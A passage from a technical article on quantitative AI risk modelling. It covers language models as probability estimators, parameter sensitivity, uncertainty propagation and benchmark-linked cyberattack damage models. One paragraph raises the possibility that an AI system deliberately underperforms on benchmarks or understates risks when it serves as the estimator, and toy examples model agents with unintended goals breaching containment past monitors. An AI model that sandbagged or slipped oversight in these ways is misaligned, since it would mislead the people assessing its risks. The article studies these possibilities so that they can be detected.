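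Checking a number also takes less time than producing one. For baseline risks without AI, Murray and colleagues took values from incident data and case studies, then had one expert review each model. *A Methodology* reports a test of this kind of review. The modellers falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers, and reviewers are less likely to notice errors that look plausible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a finished model may bias reviewers towards its values.

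### Screening for the numbers that matter

A modeller can collect a quick estimate and range for every number, calculate how much the final result changes as each number moves through its range, and use the full elicitation procedure only for the numbers that change it a lot. Suppose an attack needs two steps. The first has a probability of 0.90, with a range from 0.85 to 0.95, and the second has a probability of 0.30, with a range from 0.10 to 0.60. Varying the first changes the probability of the whole attack by about 6% in either direction. Varying the second can cut it to a third or double it, so experts should spend their time on the second step.

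If 10 of the network's 65 numbers pass this test, they need 80 answers over two rounds, and the other 55 need one quick answer each. The total falls from 520 answers to 135, plus those for the initial ranges. The saving is this large only if a few numbers account for most of the uncertainty, which isn't always the case. In the models of Murray and colleagues, the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

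Screening can also miss numbers that matter only once a safeguard is in place. If an attacker has two independent routes and the first works with probability 0.90, raising the probability of the second from 0.10 to 0.60 raises the overall chance of success only from 0.91 to 0.96. If the company closes the first route, the overall chance depends entirely on the second. The modeller should therefore repeat the screening for each safeguard under consideration. The quick ranges should also be generous, because a number given too narrow a range will look less important than it is.

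#### The 85% rule

Murray and colleagues use a simpler screen, asking experts how much AI would raise a step's probability of success only if that probability is below 85% without AI. The rule is reasonable for a single step, since going from 0.85 to certainty raises the probability of the whole attack by only 18%. But the omitted increases multiply across steps. With three such steps the possible increase is 63%, and with five the probability of the attack could more than double without changing the model's estimate.

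Applying the rule to safeguards would be dangerous. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions, and a more capable agent reduces this to 90%. The success rate has fallen by less than a tenth, but the monitor now misses ten times as many actions. For safeguards, the modeller should look at the probability of failure.

The rule can also fail when defences improve. If a new defence reduces a step's baseline from 0.90 to 0.40, AI assistance could matter a great deal at that step, but the model contains no estimate of its effect. A related problem affects steps that Murray and colleagues sometimes set to 100%, such as reconnaissance. AI may help attackers choose better targets even if reconnaissance never fails. The modellers intend the estimates for later steps to include this benefit, but experts must remember to account for it.

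### Language models as estimators

For the eight other cyber models, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates instead of the human panel. They gave it five personas, each a cybersecurity specialist with a particular background and way of reasoning. One persona leads teams that simulate attacks on large companies.

*A Methodology* describes prompting in two stages. Benchmark descriptions can be as short as a sentence, so the estimator first analyses what a system able to solve the task could do in a real attack. It then proposes a plausible range, checks its answer for over- or underconfidence, and considers whether the implied change is realistic. The modellers average the five personas' answers. They use only one round, because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. One human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values.

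#### The comparison with nine experts

The ransomware model has estimates from both the nine experts and the language model. For probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Such differences compound, so if the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each 55% too low, expected losses come out at about one-eleventh of what they should be. In the full model, the experts' figures for the increase in risk exceeded the language model's by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

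The personas also disagreed less than the experts did. This may reflect real agreement, but five descriptions given to one model may produce too little variety. As AI capability rose, the human estimates had longer tails of extreme outcomes, while the language model's uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

Some of the language model's estimates fell as the hypothetical AI's capability rose. They should not have, because the prompt stated that this AI could also solve every easier task. A modeller could remove the falls by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order, so that 0.30, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.50 become 0.30, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.50. But Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have been responding to how relevant each task was, or that its judgement of difficulty may have been more accurate than the official ranking. It is therefore worth checking the ranking before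 averaging the estimates.

Quarks and colleagues (2025), whose work *A Methodology* summarises, ran four further tests. The estimator could judge the difficulty of benchmark tasks from their descriptions, gave higher risk estimates for harder tasks, adjusted them sensibly for stronger attackers and defenders, and agreed closely with one of two human panels. In a separate check, estimates based on two cybersecurity benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Most of these tests concern direction and consistency, so an estimator that halved every probability could pass all of them except the comparison with the human panels.

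#### Tests in 2026

To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five personas to predict it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the mean of the other results. When asked to recall the scores on one benchmark without this evidence, the models made errors about three to four times as large, so memory alone doesn't explain their accuracy. The models' stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

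They also repeated the pilot study in Murray, Papadatos and colleagues' *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which experts estimated an attacker's chance of creating malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the two human panels by 5 percentage points on average, while the panels differed from each other by almost 17.

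Repeating the nine-expert ransomware study revealed a larger problem. The two language models gave very different counts for the most capable AI:

| Median estimate | Without AI | Nine experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

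The choice of language model changes the total by a factor of 19. Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher counts than the experts, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower ones. Reading the models' written reasons would not have revealed this discrepancy, because both mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and market saturation.

Another disagreement came from the wording of a question about ransoms. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one modeller notes that human experts also often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

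The second round made the ransom error worse. One Claude persona had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but it lowered its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. Discussion also reduced the difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. A modeller who wants a second opinion should therefore use another language model rather than another persona, and keep the first-round answers.

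Each rerun of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, a modeller can use several language models for the quick first round of screening and send the numbers they disagree on to human experts. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because the models may make the same mistake.

Other researchers now use language models to supply all of a network's parameters. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, obtained 99 parameters for a network about patients' intentions to consult a doctor of traditional Indian medicine. They collected answers from many personas, discarded the extremes and averaged the rest. They then generated artificial data from the network and re-estimated its probability tables from those data. This step can't add knowledge about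 patients, because the data come from the tables.

*ANCHOR* (2026) also asks a language model directly for a causal network's conditional probabilities, and smooths the answers to keep the calculation stable. It builds on earlier work, including AutoElicit by Capstick and colleagues (2025), that uses language models to supply prior distributions. Data can then correct these priors, but there is little data for most parameters of an AI risk model.

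### The circularity objection

Using language models to estimate the risks of language models seems circular. In the study by Murray and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates, and its own score on one benchmark defined the current level of AI capability. If a model misjudges what systems like itself can do, its estimates will contain that mistake at every step. A model's agreement with human experts is also less independent than it looks, because language models learn from what experts write.

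Defenders of the method can reply that an estimator should be judged on its accuracy, and that human experts are not very accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only the internet to succeed, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. A language model that matched these forecasters would have overestimated success with AI by a factor of about five. Murray and colleagues argue that language models would be useful even if they only equalled human forecasters, because modellers could obtain far more estimates.

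That reply assumes the estimator is trying to be accurate. *A Methodology* warns that a system may deliberately do badly on the benchmarks that feed a risk model, which would lower the estimates in every scenario. If the same system is also the estimator, it could lower them again. To check for this, modellers can put the same question to an estimator twice, once as part of an AI risk assessment and once as an ordinary security or engineering problem, and compare the answers.

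Questions with known answers are a weaker check here, because a model could recognise them, answer them accurately, and still understate the risks that nobody can measure. Using models from different developers as estimators offers some protection.

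## How parameter errors reach the final risk estimate

Whoever supplies the numbers for a network, some of them will be wrong. The damage depends on where the error lies and on what the company wants to know. Take the earlier loss-of-control example, with a probability of 0.05 for an unintended goal, 0.2 for a breach, and 0.3 or 0.01 for an incident after a breach with or without the goal. The probability of an incident is

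0.2 × (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0049

This estimate can go wrong in three ways:

- **A wrong number.** If breaches really happen half as often, the true probability is 0.0025.
- **A wrong combination rule.** The calculation treats the goal and the breach as independent. If agents with an unintended goal break out 40% of the time, while the overall rate stays at 20%, the true probability is 0.0078.
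- **A missing path.** If the model lists only half the ways in which an agent without such a goal can cause an incident after a breach, 0.01 should be 0.02, and the true probability is 0.0068.

Better elicitation corrects only the wrong number. Experts could answer every question in the model perfectly and leave the other two errors in place.

### Varying one number at a time

A sensitivity function shows how a result changes when one table entry changes and the others stay fixed. Without evidence, the function is a straight line, because each joint state's probability is a product that contains the entry at most once. If x is the probability of an incident given both the goal and a breach, then

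P(incident) = 0.0019 + 0.01x

The slope, 0.01, is the probability that the goal and the breach occur together. Raising x from 0.30 to 0.31 therefore adds only 0.0001 to the total, or 2%. The matching entry for agents without the goal has a slope of 0.19, because breaches by those agents are 19 times as common. Raising that entry from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 39% to the total, although an expert might consider the two values practically the same.

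With evidence, the function is a ratio of two straight lines, because a conditional probability is one probability divided by another. Once an incident has happened, the probability that the agent had an unintended goal is

P(goal | incident) = 0.01x / (0.01x + 0.0019)

| x | Probability of an incident | Probability of the goal after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0049 | 0.61 |
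| 0.6 | 0.0079 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.0109 | 0.83 |

Such a curve can be steep in one place and almost flat in another. In Rohmer's example from the small medical network with the brain tumour, a patient with raised calcium who is not in a coma has a tumour with probability 0.03 / (1.03 − x), where x is the probability of a coma given raised calcium and no tumour. Increasing x from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the probability of a tumour from 0.13 to 0.38. Lowering x by the same amount, to 0.65, reduces it only to 0.08.

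If a variable has more than two levels, changing one entry means changing the rest of its row. Modellers usually scale the other entries in proportion. If the probability of low detection rises from 0.20 to 0.36 in a row of 0.20/0.50/0.30, the other two entries become 0.40 and 0.24.

Varying one number at a time can understate the combined effect of several errors. Doubling the probability of the goal adds 0.0029 to the incident estimate, and doubling x adds 0.0030, but doubling both adds 0.0089. Rohmer notes that sensitivity functions for many entries at once soon become intractable. A global analysis instead varies all the entries together and calculates how much each contributes to the variance of the result.

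### Experiments with noise and rounding

In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) tested how precise the probabilities need to be by adding noise to them in working networks. Even large amounts of noise reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Reducing four levels of severity to "present" and "absent" had no significant effect.

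In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) added random noise to the log odds of the probabilities in three parts of a network for liver and bile diseases, with 42, 146 and 245 variables. At the lowest noise level, one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds by 10, so a probability of 0.8 could easily become 0.29 or 0.98. They made 273 versions of the networks and ran them 291,200 times on artificial patients. Noise in the link probabilities did the most harm, mainly by making the networks miss diseases that were present, while noise in the leak probabilities mainly produced false alarms.

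This robustness is partly due to the performance measure, which was the average probability that a network gave to the true diagnosis. Under this measure, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a disease is present in 70% of similar cases, a system that always answers 0.7 scores 0.58. A system that answers 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half also scores 0.58, although it is badly wrong about individual patients.

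Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the test on HEPAR II, the liver network mentioned earlier. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose with noise, but the order of the diagnoses changed for individual patients. They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical models. Accuracy fell as noise increased, but hardly at all when one standard deviation of noise changed the odds by a factor of less than about 1.6. Accuracy suffered least from noise that made probabilities more extreme, as overconfident experts do, and most from noise that pulled them towards the middle.

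#### The trouble with zeros

An earlier study by the same researchers rounded all 2,139 numbers in HEPAR II to coarser and coarser scales. Onisko and Druzdzel (2011), in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, found that accuracy collapsed, but almost entirely because rounding had turned small probabilities into zeros. When they replaced those zeros with a tiny probability, most of the accuracy returned:

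| Rounded to the nearest | Share of entries that are zero | Correct diagnoses, zeros kept | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 68% | 16.1% | 47.9% |

A zero can permanently rule out the correct disease on the strength of one finding.

Adding noise to a zero that belongs in the probability table also reduces accuracy. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 1991) tested a network that covered 63 diseases of the lymph system and diagnosed 98.3% of 60 test cases correctly. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every probability, including zeros and ones, reduced this to 90.0%. Accuracy was 96.6% when zeros and ones were left unchanged and noise of 0.005 was added to the log-odds of the other probabilities.

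Those two noise levels aren't equivalent, because log-odds noise of 0.005 moves a probability of 0.5 by only about 0.001. Log-odds noise of 0.25 and direct noise of 0.05 are a fairer comparison, because they disturb probabilities near 0.5 by similar amounts. Accuracy was 90.3% with the log-odds noise and 70.7% with the direct noise, so the extreme probabilities still account for much of the lost accuracy.

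#### Missing variables

Onisko and Druzdzel removed variables and arrows from models in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure*, a companion to the 2024 study. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a model for interpreting fetal heart recordings, removing the most important 20% of the variables reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing 40% reduced it to 0.64. Most models tolerated a few omissions. Onisko and Druzdzel advise modellers to work on the structure first and worry less about the precision of the numbers.

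After each removal, the remaining tables were refitted to patient data, which let them compensate for part of the loss. An AI risk modeller has no comparable data to refit to, so a missing path may do more harm in an AI risk model than these results suggest.

### Why forecasts of rare events are different

A diagnostic network usually has enough evidence to outweigh an error in a starting probability. Suppose a disease has a starting probability of 0.01, and five independent findings each multiply its odds by 5. The final probability is 0.97. If the starting probability should have been 0.03, the final probability should be 0.99, which leads to the same diagnosis. A forecast of an attack with several necessary steps has no such findings to correct it. If one step is three times as likely as the model assumes, the whole attack is also three times as likely.

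*Bayesian Network Classifiers with Reduced Precision Parameters* describes a common belief that parameter errors matter little when the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1 and the competing answers end up with clearly different probabilities. Models of catastrophe don't meet the first condition, and a forecast often has no competing answers to compare. Henrion and colleagues warn that prediction may be more sensitive to these errors than diagnosis. They add that their networks consisted of noisy-OR and similar tables, so other kinds of table may behave differently.

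Two of the reassuring results from diagnosis do not hold in a forecast. In HEPAR II, it made little difference whether the researchers replaced zeros with 0.0001 or 0.01. In the loss-of-control example, using those two values for agents without an unintended goal gives incident probabilities of 0.0030 and 0.0049, respectively. If such agents were the only route to an incident, the results would differ by a factor of 100. Overconfidence is also relatively harmless in diagnosis, where it tends to strengthen the leading answer. But if overconfident experts halve each of three small probabilities along a path to harm, the estimate for that path is one-eighth of what it should be.

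### Carrying uncertainty through the model

Monte Carlo sampling converts uncertainty about the inputs into uncertainty about the result. The modeller gives each uncertain entry a distribution, and software draws one value from each, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval. The distribution is usually a beta for a yes/no variable, and a Dirichlet, which generalises the beta, for a variable with more levels.

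The interval around the risk estimate will usually be too narrow if the software draws every input independently. High draws for some inputs then cancel low draws for others, whereas real errors often go in the same direction. An expert who overrates AI systems at one step of an attack will probably overrate them at the next. This problem remains even when the modeller has correctly accounted for how success at one step depends on success at another.

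Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a best estimate of 0.1 and a 90% range from about 0.03 to 0.3, a factor of 3 either way. The best estimate for the whole attack is 0.0001. If the errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale and each pair has correlation ρ, the 90% range for n steps extends either way by a factor of

3^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Factor either way | 90% range for the attack |
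|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.00001 to 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.000001 to 0.008 |

The first row would reassure a company that wants to keep the probability below 0.001, but the other rows would worry it. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends, preserves the tendency of some experts to give higher answers than others, but it can't represent an error that all the experts share. To represent a shared error, the modeller can draw one extra number in each run that raises or lowers all the related entries together.

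Independent sampling can also make the interval too wide. If experts overrate AI in general, they may overrate both the agent trying to escape and the AI monitor watching it, and the two errors would partly cancel.

### Intervals in place of probabilities

A credal network needs no distributions. Each entry has a lowest and a highest plausible value, and software finds the lowest and highest results that any combination of them allows. Suppose experts in the loss-of-control example give 0.02 to 0.10 for the goal, 0.1 to 0.3 for a breach, 0.1 to 0.6 for an incident with both, and 0.001 to 0.02 for an incident after a breach without the goal. The bounds are

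Lowest: 0.1 × (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 0.0003
Highest: 0.3 × (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.023

The highest value is almost 80 times the lowest. Monte Carlo sampling would rarely produce a value near either end. If the draws were independent and uniform, all four would fall in the top tenth of their ranges only once in 10,000 runs on average. The credal bounds allow for errors that all go the same way, but they don't show which values in between are more plausible.

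Rohmer compares these methods with evidential networks, in which experts can assign some weight to "undecided". An expert who knows only that a safeguard works at least 80% of the time assigns 0.8 to "works" and 0.2 to "undecided", so the probability that it works lies between 0.8 and 1.

| Method | What the modeller supplies | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity function | one entry to vary | a line or curve | holds the other entries fixed |
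| Monte Carlo sampling | a distribution for each entry | a distribution | depends on the assumed distributions, can be slow |
| Credal network | a range for each entry | lowest and highest values | needs special software, can be slow |
| Evidential network | weights, including "undecided" | lowest and highest values | awkward for variables with many levels |

Supporters of intervals object that a probability distribution can imply more knowledge than anyone has. But Rohmer also cites a warning that the more elaborate methods may confuse decision-makers more than help them. For a small network, calculating the bounds as well as an ordinary Monte Carlo interval takes little extra work, and a large gap between the two is a reason to ask experts whether the errors in their estimates might be related. Neither calculation will reveal a path missing from the model.

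### How much error each use can tolerate

Suppose the company must keep the probability of an incident below 0.006 and can afford one of two safeguards. A containment upgrade would prevent 40% of breaches, and a new training method would remove 80% of unintended goals. The three errors from the start of the section affect its conclusions differently:

| Question | Original model | Wrong number | Wrong rule | Missing path |
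|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an incident | 0.0049 | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0068 |
| Below the limit of 0.006? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Better safeguard | training | training | training | containment |
| Probability of the goal after an incident | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

The wrong breach probability makes the original estimate twice as high as it should be but doesn't change the other three answers. It multiplies the probability of both routes to an incident, so it cancels out when the company compares safeguards or reasons back from an incident. Adding the missing path changes the total by less but reverses the choice of safeguard. It also makes an unintended goal the less likely explanation for an incident, so investigators who trusted the original model might retrain an agent whose goals were fine.

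An error is more likely to change a threshold decision when the estimate is close to the limit. With a limit of 0.05, none of these errors would change the decision. The direction of the error also matters. Jackson and colleagues point out that models cover only some possible scenarios, so many in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. Such a model can show that a risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one. They suggest using conservative assumptions and upper bounds for threshold decisions, while lower bounds or rough directions may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

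A ranking doesn't settle whether the better safeguard is worth its price, since that depends on the absolute probability again.

### Checking a model without outcomes

Modellers would normally test a risk model against what later happened, but this helps little when the events are rare. If the yearly probability of an incident at one company is 0.0049, there is a 61% chance that a hundred companies will all go a year without one. If the true probability were twice as high, that chance would still be 37%, so a year without incidents does little to distinguish the two probabilities.

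One alternative is to check whether the model's conclusions are stable. In the example, training is the better safeguard as long as fewer than 1.4% of breaches by agents without an unintended goal lead to an incident. Experts who are unsure whether the rate is 0.5% or 1% can still accept that ranking, but those who consider 2% plausible can't. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the most influential inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. One way to measure influence is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could enter the calculation. Stability shows that a model is coherent, but not that it is correct.

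Building several models with different structures tests assumptions that sensitivity analysis does not. The original model and the two variants with a different rule or an extra path form a small ensemble. Training does better in two of the models and containment does better in one, so the company should investigate what agents without unintended goals can do after a breach. Weather forecasters give more weight to models with better past forecasts. Without outcomes to compare these models against, there is no similar basis for weighting them, so it's safer to report their results separately than as a single average. Agreement between the models is also weak evidence if they all omit the same path.

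Experiments can test parts of a model. In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their success at a task with that of the others. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the model's estimate before adding it to the model, because afterwards the comparison is no longer an independent test. In the laboratory trial described earlier, language models did not help novices as forecasters had expected, so a biological risk model built on those forecasts would have been wrong at that step.

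However, such a trial tests only the steps and people it includes, and it does not measure how many people would attempt an attack. It also needs a large sample when successes are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 participants in each group.

In their work on cyber risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose checking a model's structure with validity tests adapted from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Reviewers compare the model's causal arrows with established descriptions of how attacks unfold, look for missing variables, and check whether the outputs rise and fall with the results of red-team exercises. After a new kind of incident, modellers can also enter only what people knew beforehand and check whether the model would have given the incident a reasonable probability. One suggested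 case is a 2025 espionage campaign in which an AI system carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A single incident can't show whether a probability of 0.01 should have been 0.02, but it can reveal a path to which the model gave no probability.

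## Models of AI-enabled cyberattack

The nine cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues use many of the simplifications described so far. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage from one type of attack, first without AI and then with increasingly capable AI systems. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the top cyber units of leading states. To choose these attacks, the modellers combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept the combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to get worse with AI.

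### Four factors

Each model multiplies four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The model of ransomware attacks on small companies starts with 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year without AI. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly damage is $102 million. The modellers compared this baseline with outside figures. It implies a ransom income of about $210,000 per group member. If all such criminals earned similar amounts, they would take about $600 million a year, while reported worldwide payments were $813 million in 2024. The comparison doesn't test the estimate of recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage per attack.

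To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the models use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or spreading through it. The modellers chose this over a detailed attack tree for a typical network because they judged that no single network was typical enough, that data at that level were too sparse, and that experts might not be able to supply all the numbers. With tactics, an expert gives one probability for "spreading through the network" even if the attacker has to do it several times.

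The table shows the five steps of the ransomware attack for which AI changes the estimate. The values with AI are the most likely ones according to the language-model estimator.

| Step | Benchmark | Without AI | With AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Execution | BountyBench | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
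| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Cybench | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| **Product** | | **0.11** | **0.18** | **0.23** |

The AI of October 2025 raises no step's probability of success by more than about a fifth, but it raises the product of those probabilities by more than 60%. The products are only a rough guide, because Murray and colleagues sample each step's probability from a wide distribution. For initial access with the AI of October 2025, the 90% range is 0.18 to 0.93.

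### Tying the numbers to benchmarks

The modellers wanted to update their estimates for each new AI system without questioning experts again, so they asked experts to estimate each factor for a hypothetical AI that can solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones. To apply the model to a real system, a user looks up the system's benchmark scores and selects the matching capability level.

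The modellers considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two. They often rejected a benchmark because its questions were multiple choice or because a language model graded the answers. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, which the modellers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the modellers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings.

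In the ransomware model, each expert makes 50 estimates per round, five for each of ten factors. Over two rounds, this amounts to 400 numbers and takes weeks or months. The total is this low because each factor depends on only one benchmark. If every factor depended on both, each would need 25 estimates, one for each combination of benchmark levels, or 250 per round.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for lateral movement or ransom negotiations, and that ransom size is probably not closely related to either. They use Cybench for ransoms because it includes cryptography puzzles, and the quality of the encryption may affect what victims pay.

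Converting a score into a level also takes some improvisation. The best system with published BountyBench results had found five flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. These positions add up to 113, and positions 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the modellers set the system's level at task 14. The estimates therefore describe an AI that solves the 14 easiest tasks, although the real system had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

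The human panel had not judged task 14, so the modellers took its estimates from another task, which the paper ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, then under their own rule they should have used the task ranked 3rd, one level lower.

### The simplifications and their likely errors

| Simplification | What the model leaves out | Likely error in the estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
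| Each step simply succeeds or fails | damage from partly successful attacks | too low |
| Every step is necessary | ways around a failed step | too low |
| Each step depends only on the previous one | causes that all the steps share | too low |
| OR gates have no leak and assume independence | unlisted techniques, shared causes of success | either way |
| The chance of success doesn't affect the number of attackers | people attracted by better odds | too low |
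| One benchmark per factor | abilities that the chosen benchmark doesn't measure | either way |
| Defenders don't respond to AI | new defences | too high |
| Attackers have full access to the AI | developers' safeguards | too high |

The first simplification is to treat a failed attack as harmless. Suppose that, besides the 6.4% of attempts that succeed completely, another 10% steal data but fail to encrypt anything, costing the victim $300,000 each. These partial successes add $30,000 of expected damage per attempt to the $51,000 from complete successes, so the model misses more than a third of the total. A smaller error makes the model overestimate damage. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces is more likely to fail later, and experts who picture a clean success at each step will overlook this.

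The modellers limit the second error by leaving out tactics whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. A tactic they keep may still be necessary only some of the time. If the first computer an attacker reaches holds everything worth stealing in 20% of cases, the probability of success for lateral movement should be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72 instead of 0.65.

Conditioning each step's probability only on the previous step underestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds when all the steps share a cause. Linking the steps to benchmark levels corrects for this when the shared cause is the AI's capability, but not when it is the attacker's skill or the target's weak defences.

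The OR gates underestimate an attacker's chance of success by leaving out some techniques, and overestimate it by treating the listed techniques as independent. If an attacker can try two techniques that each work with probability 0.4, the gate gives 0.64. Adding an unlisted technique that works 10% of the time would raise this to 0.68. But if the second technique works in 70% of the cases where the first does, the probability that at least one works is only 0.52. The error from assuming independence will often be larger, because the same attacker and the same AI are behind both techniques. If the attacker can try only one technique, the models use a separate rule, CHOICE, which would give 0.4 in this example.

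In all nine models, the number of attackers and their chance of success can both vary with AI capability, which captures part of the link between them. The models leave out how attackers react to better odds. Experts who consider only technical barriers might estimate that AI increases the number of attackers by 20%. If better odds attract 30% more on top of that, the estimate of total damage is 23% too low.

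Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They leave out safeguards because determined attackers can still get around them. Both omissions could matter a great deal. For example, if AI multiplies an attacker's expected damage by 5 but only 40% of attackers get usable access, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6.

More of the errors lower the estimates than raise them, but their sizes are unknown, so the net effect could go either way. Their effect on the increase due to AI is easier to judge. An error that changes the estimates with and without AI by the same factor cancels in their ratio. The error from partly successful attacks may nearly cancel in this way. Safeguards and AI-based defences affect only the estimate with AI, so leaving them out exaggerates the increase.

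### What the models found

With the AI systems of October 2025, total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The models generally gave larger increases at the highest benchmark level.

| Scenario | Attacker's level (1 to 5) | Total risk | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | 1 | rises most | rises |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | 2 | rises | no increase |
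| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | rises | rises |
| Denial of service | 3 | rises | rises |
| Ransomware, small companies | 3 | rises | rises |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | falls | rises |
| Sabotage of a regional power supplier | 4 | rises | rises |
| Sabotage of a major power supplier | 4 | rises | rises |
| State espionage | 5 | falls | falls |

The two falls are partly an artefact of how the language model gave its estimates. In its written reasons, it argued that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. It also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models calculate the average as

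mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

A baseline estimate of 0 (low), 10 (most likely) and 100 (high) has a mean of 23. If the estimator then gives 5, 12 and 25 with AI, the most likely value rises by a fifth, but the mean falls to 13 because the high value is lower. Some of the increases in other scenarios may be too small for the same reason.

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each of the four factors contributed to the increase in total damage. No factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, and each of the other three mattered a great deal in some scenarios and little in others. Because the factors multiply, a factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which it rises. If AI multiplied attackers by 3, attempts by 2, success by 1.5 and damage by 1.2, total damage would be 10.8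 times as high, and the shares would be 46%, 29%, 17% and 8% respectively.

In the models, AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Comparing small and large targets was meant to show whether AI lets attackers move on to better-defended victims, but the ransomware models showed no clear sign of this. In the models of power suppliers, more attackers turned to large targets, but successful attacks grew less on large targets than on small ones.

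Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results useful for relative comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Even these comparisons need care, because eight of the nine models rely entirely on language-model estimates of the effect of AI, and in two of them, whether the risk rose or fell depended partly on how wide the estimator's ranges were.

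### When a benchmark is saturated

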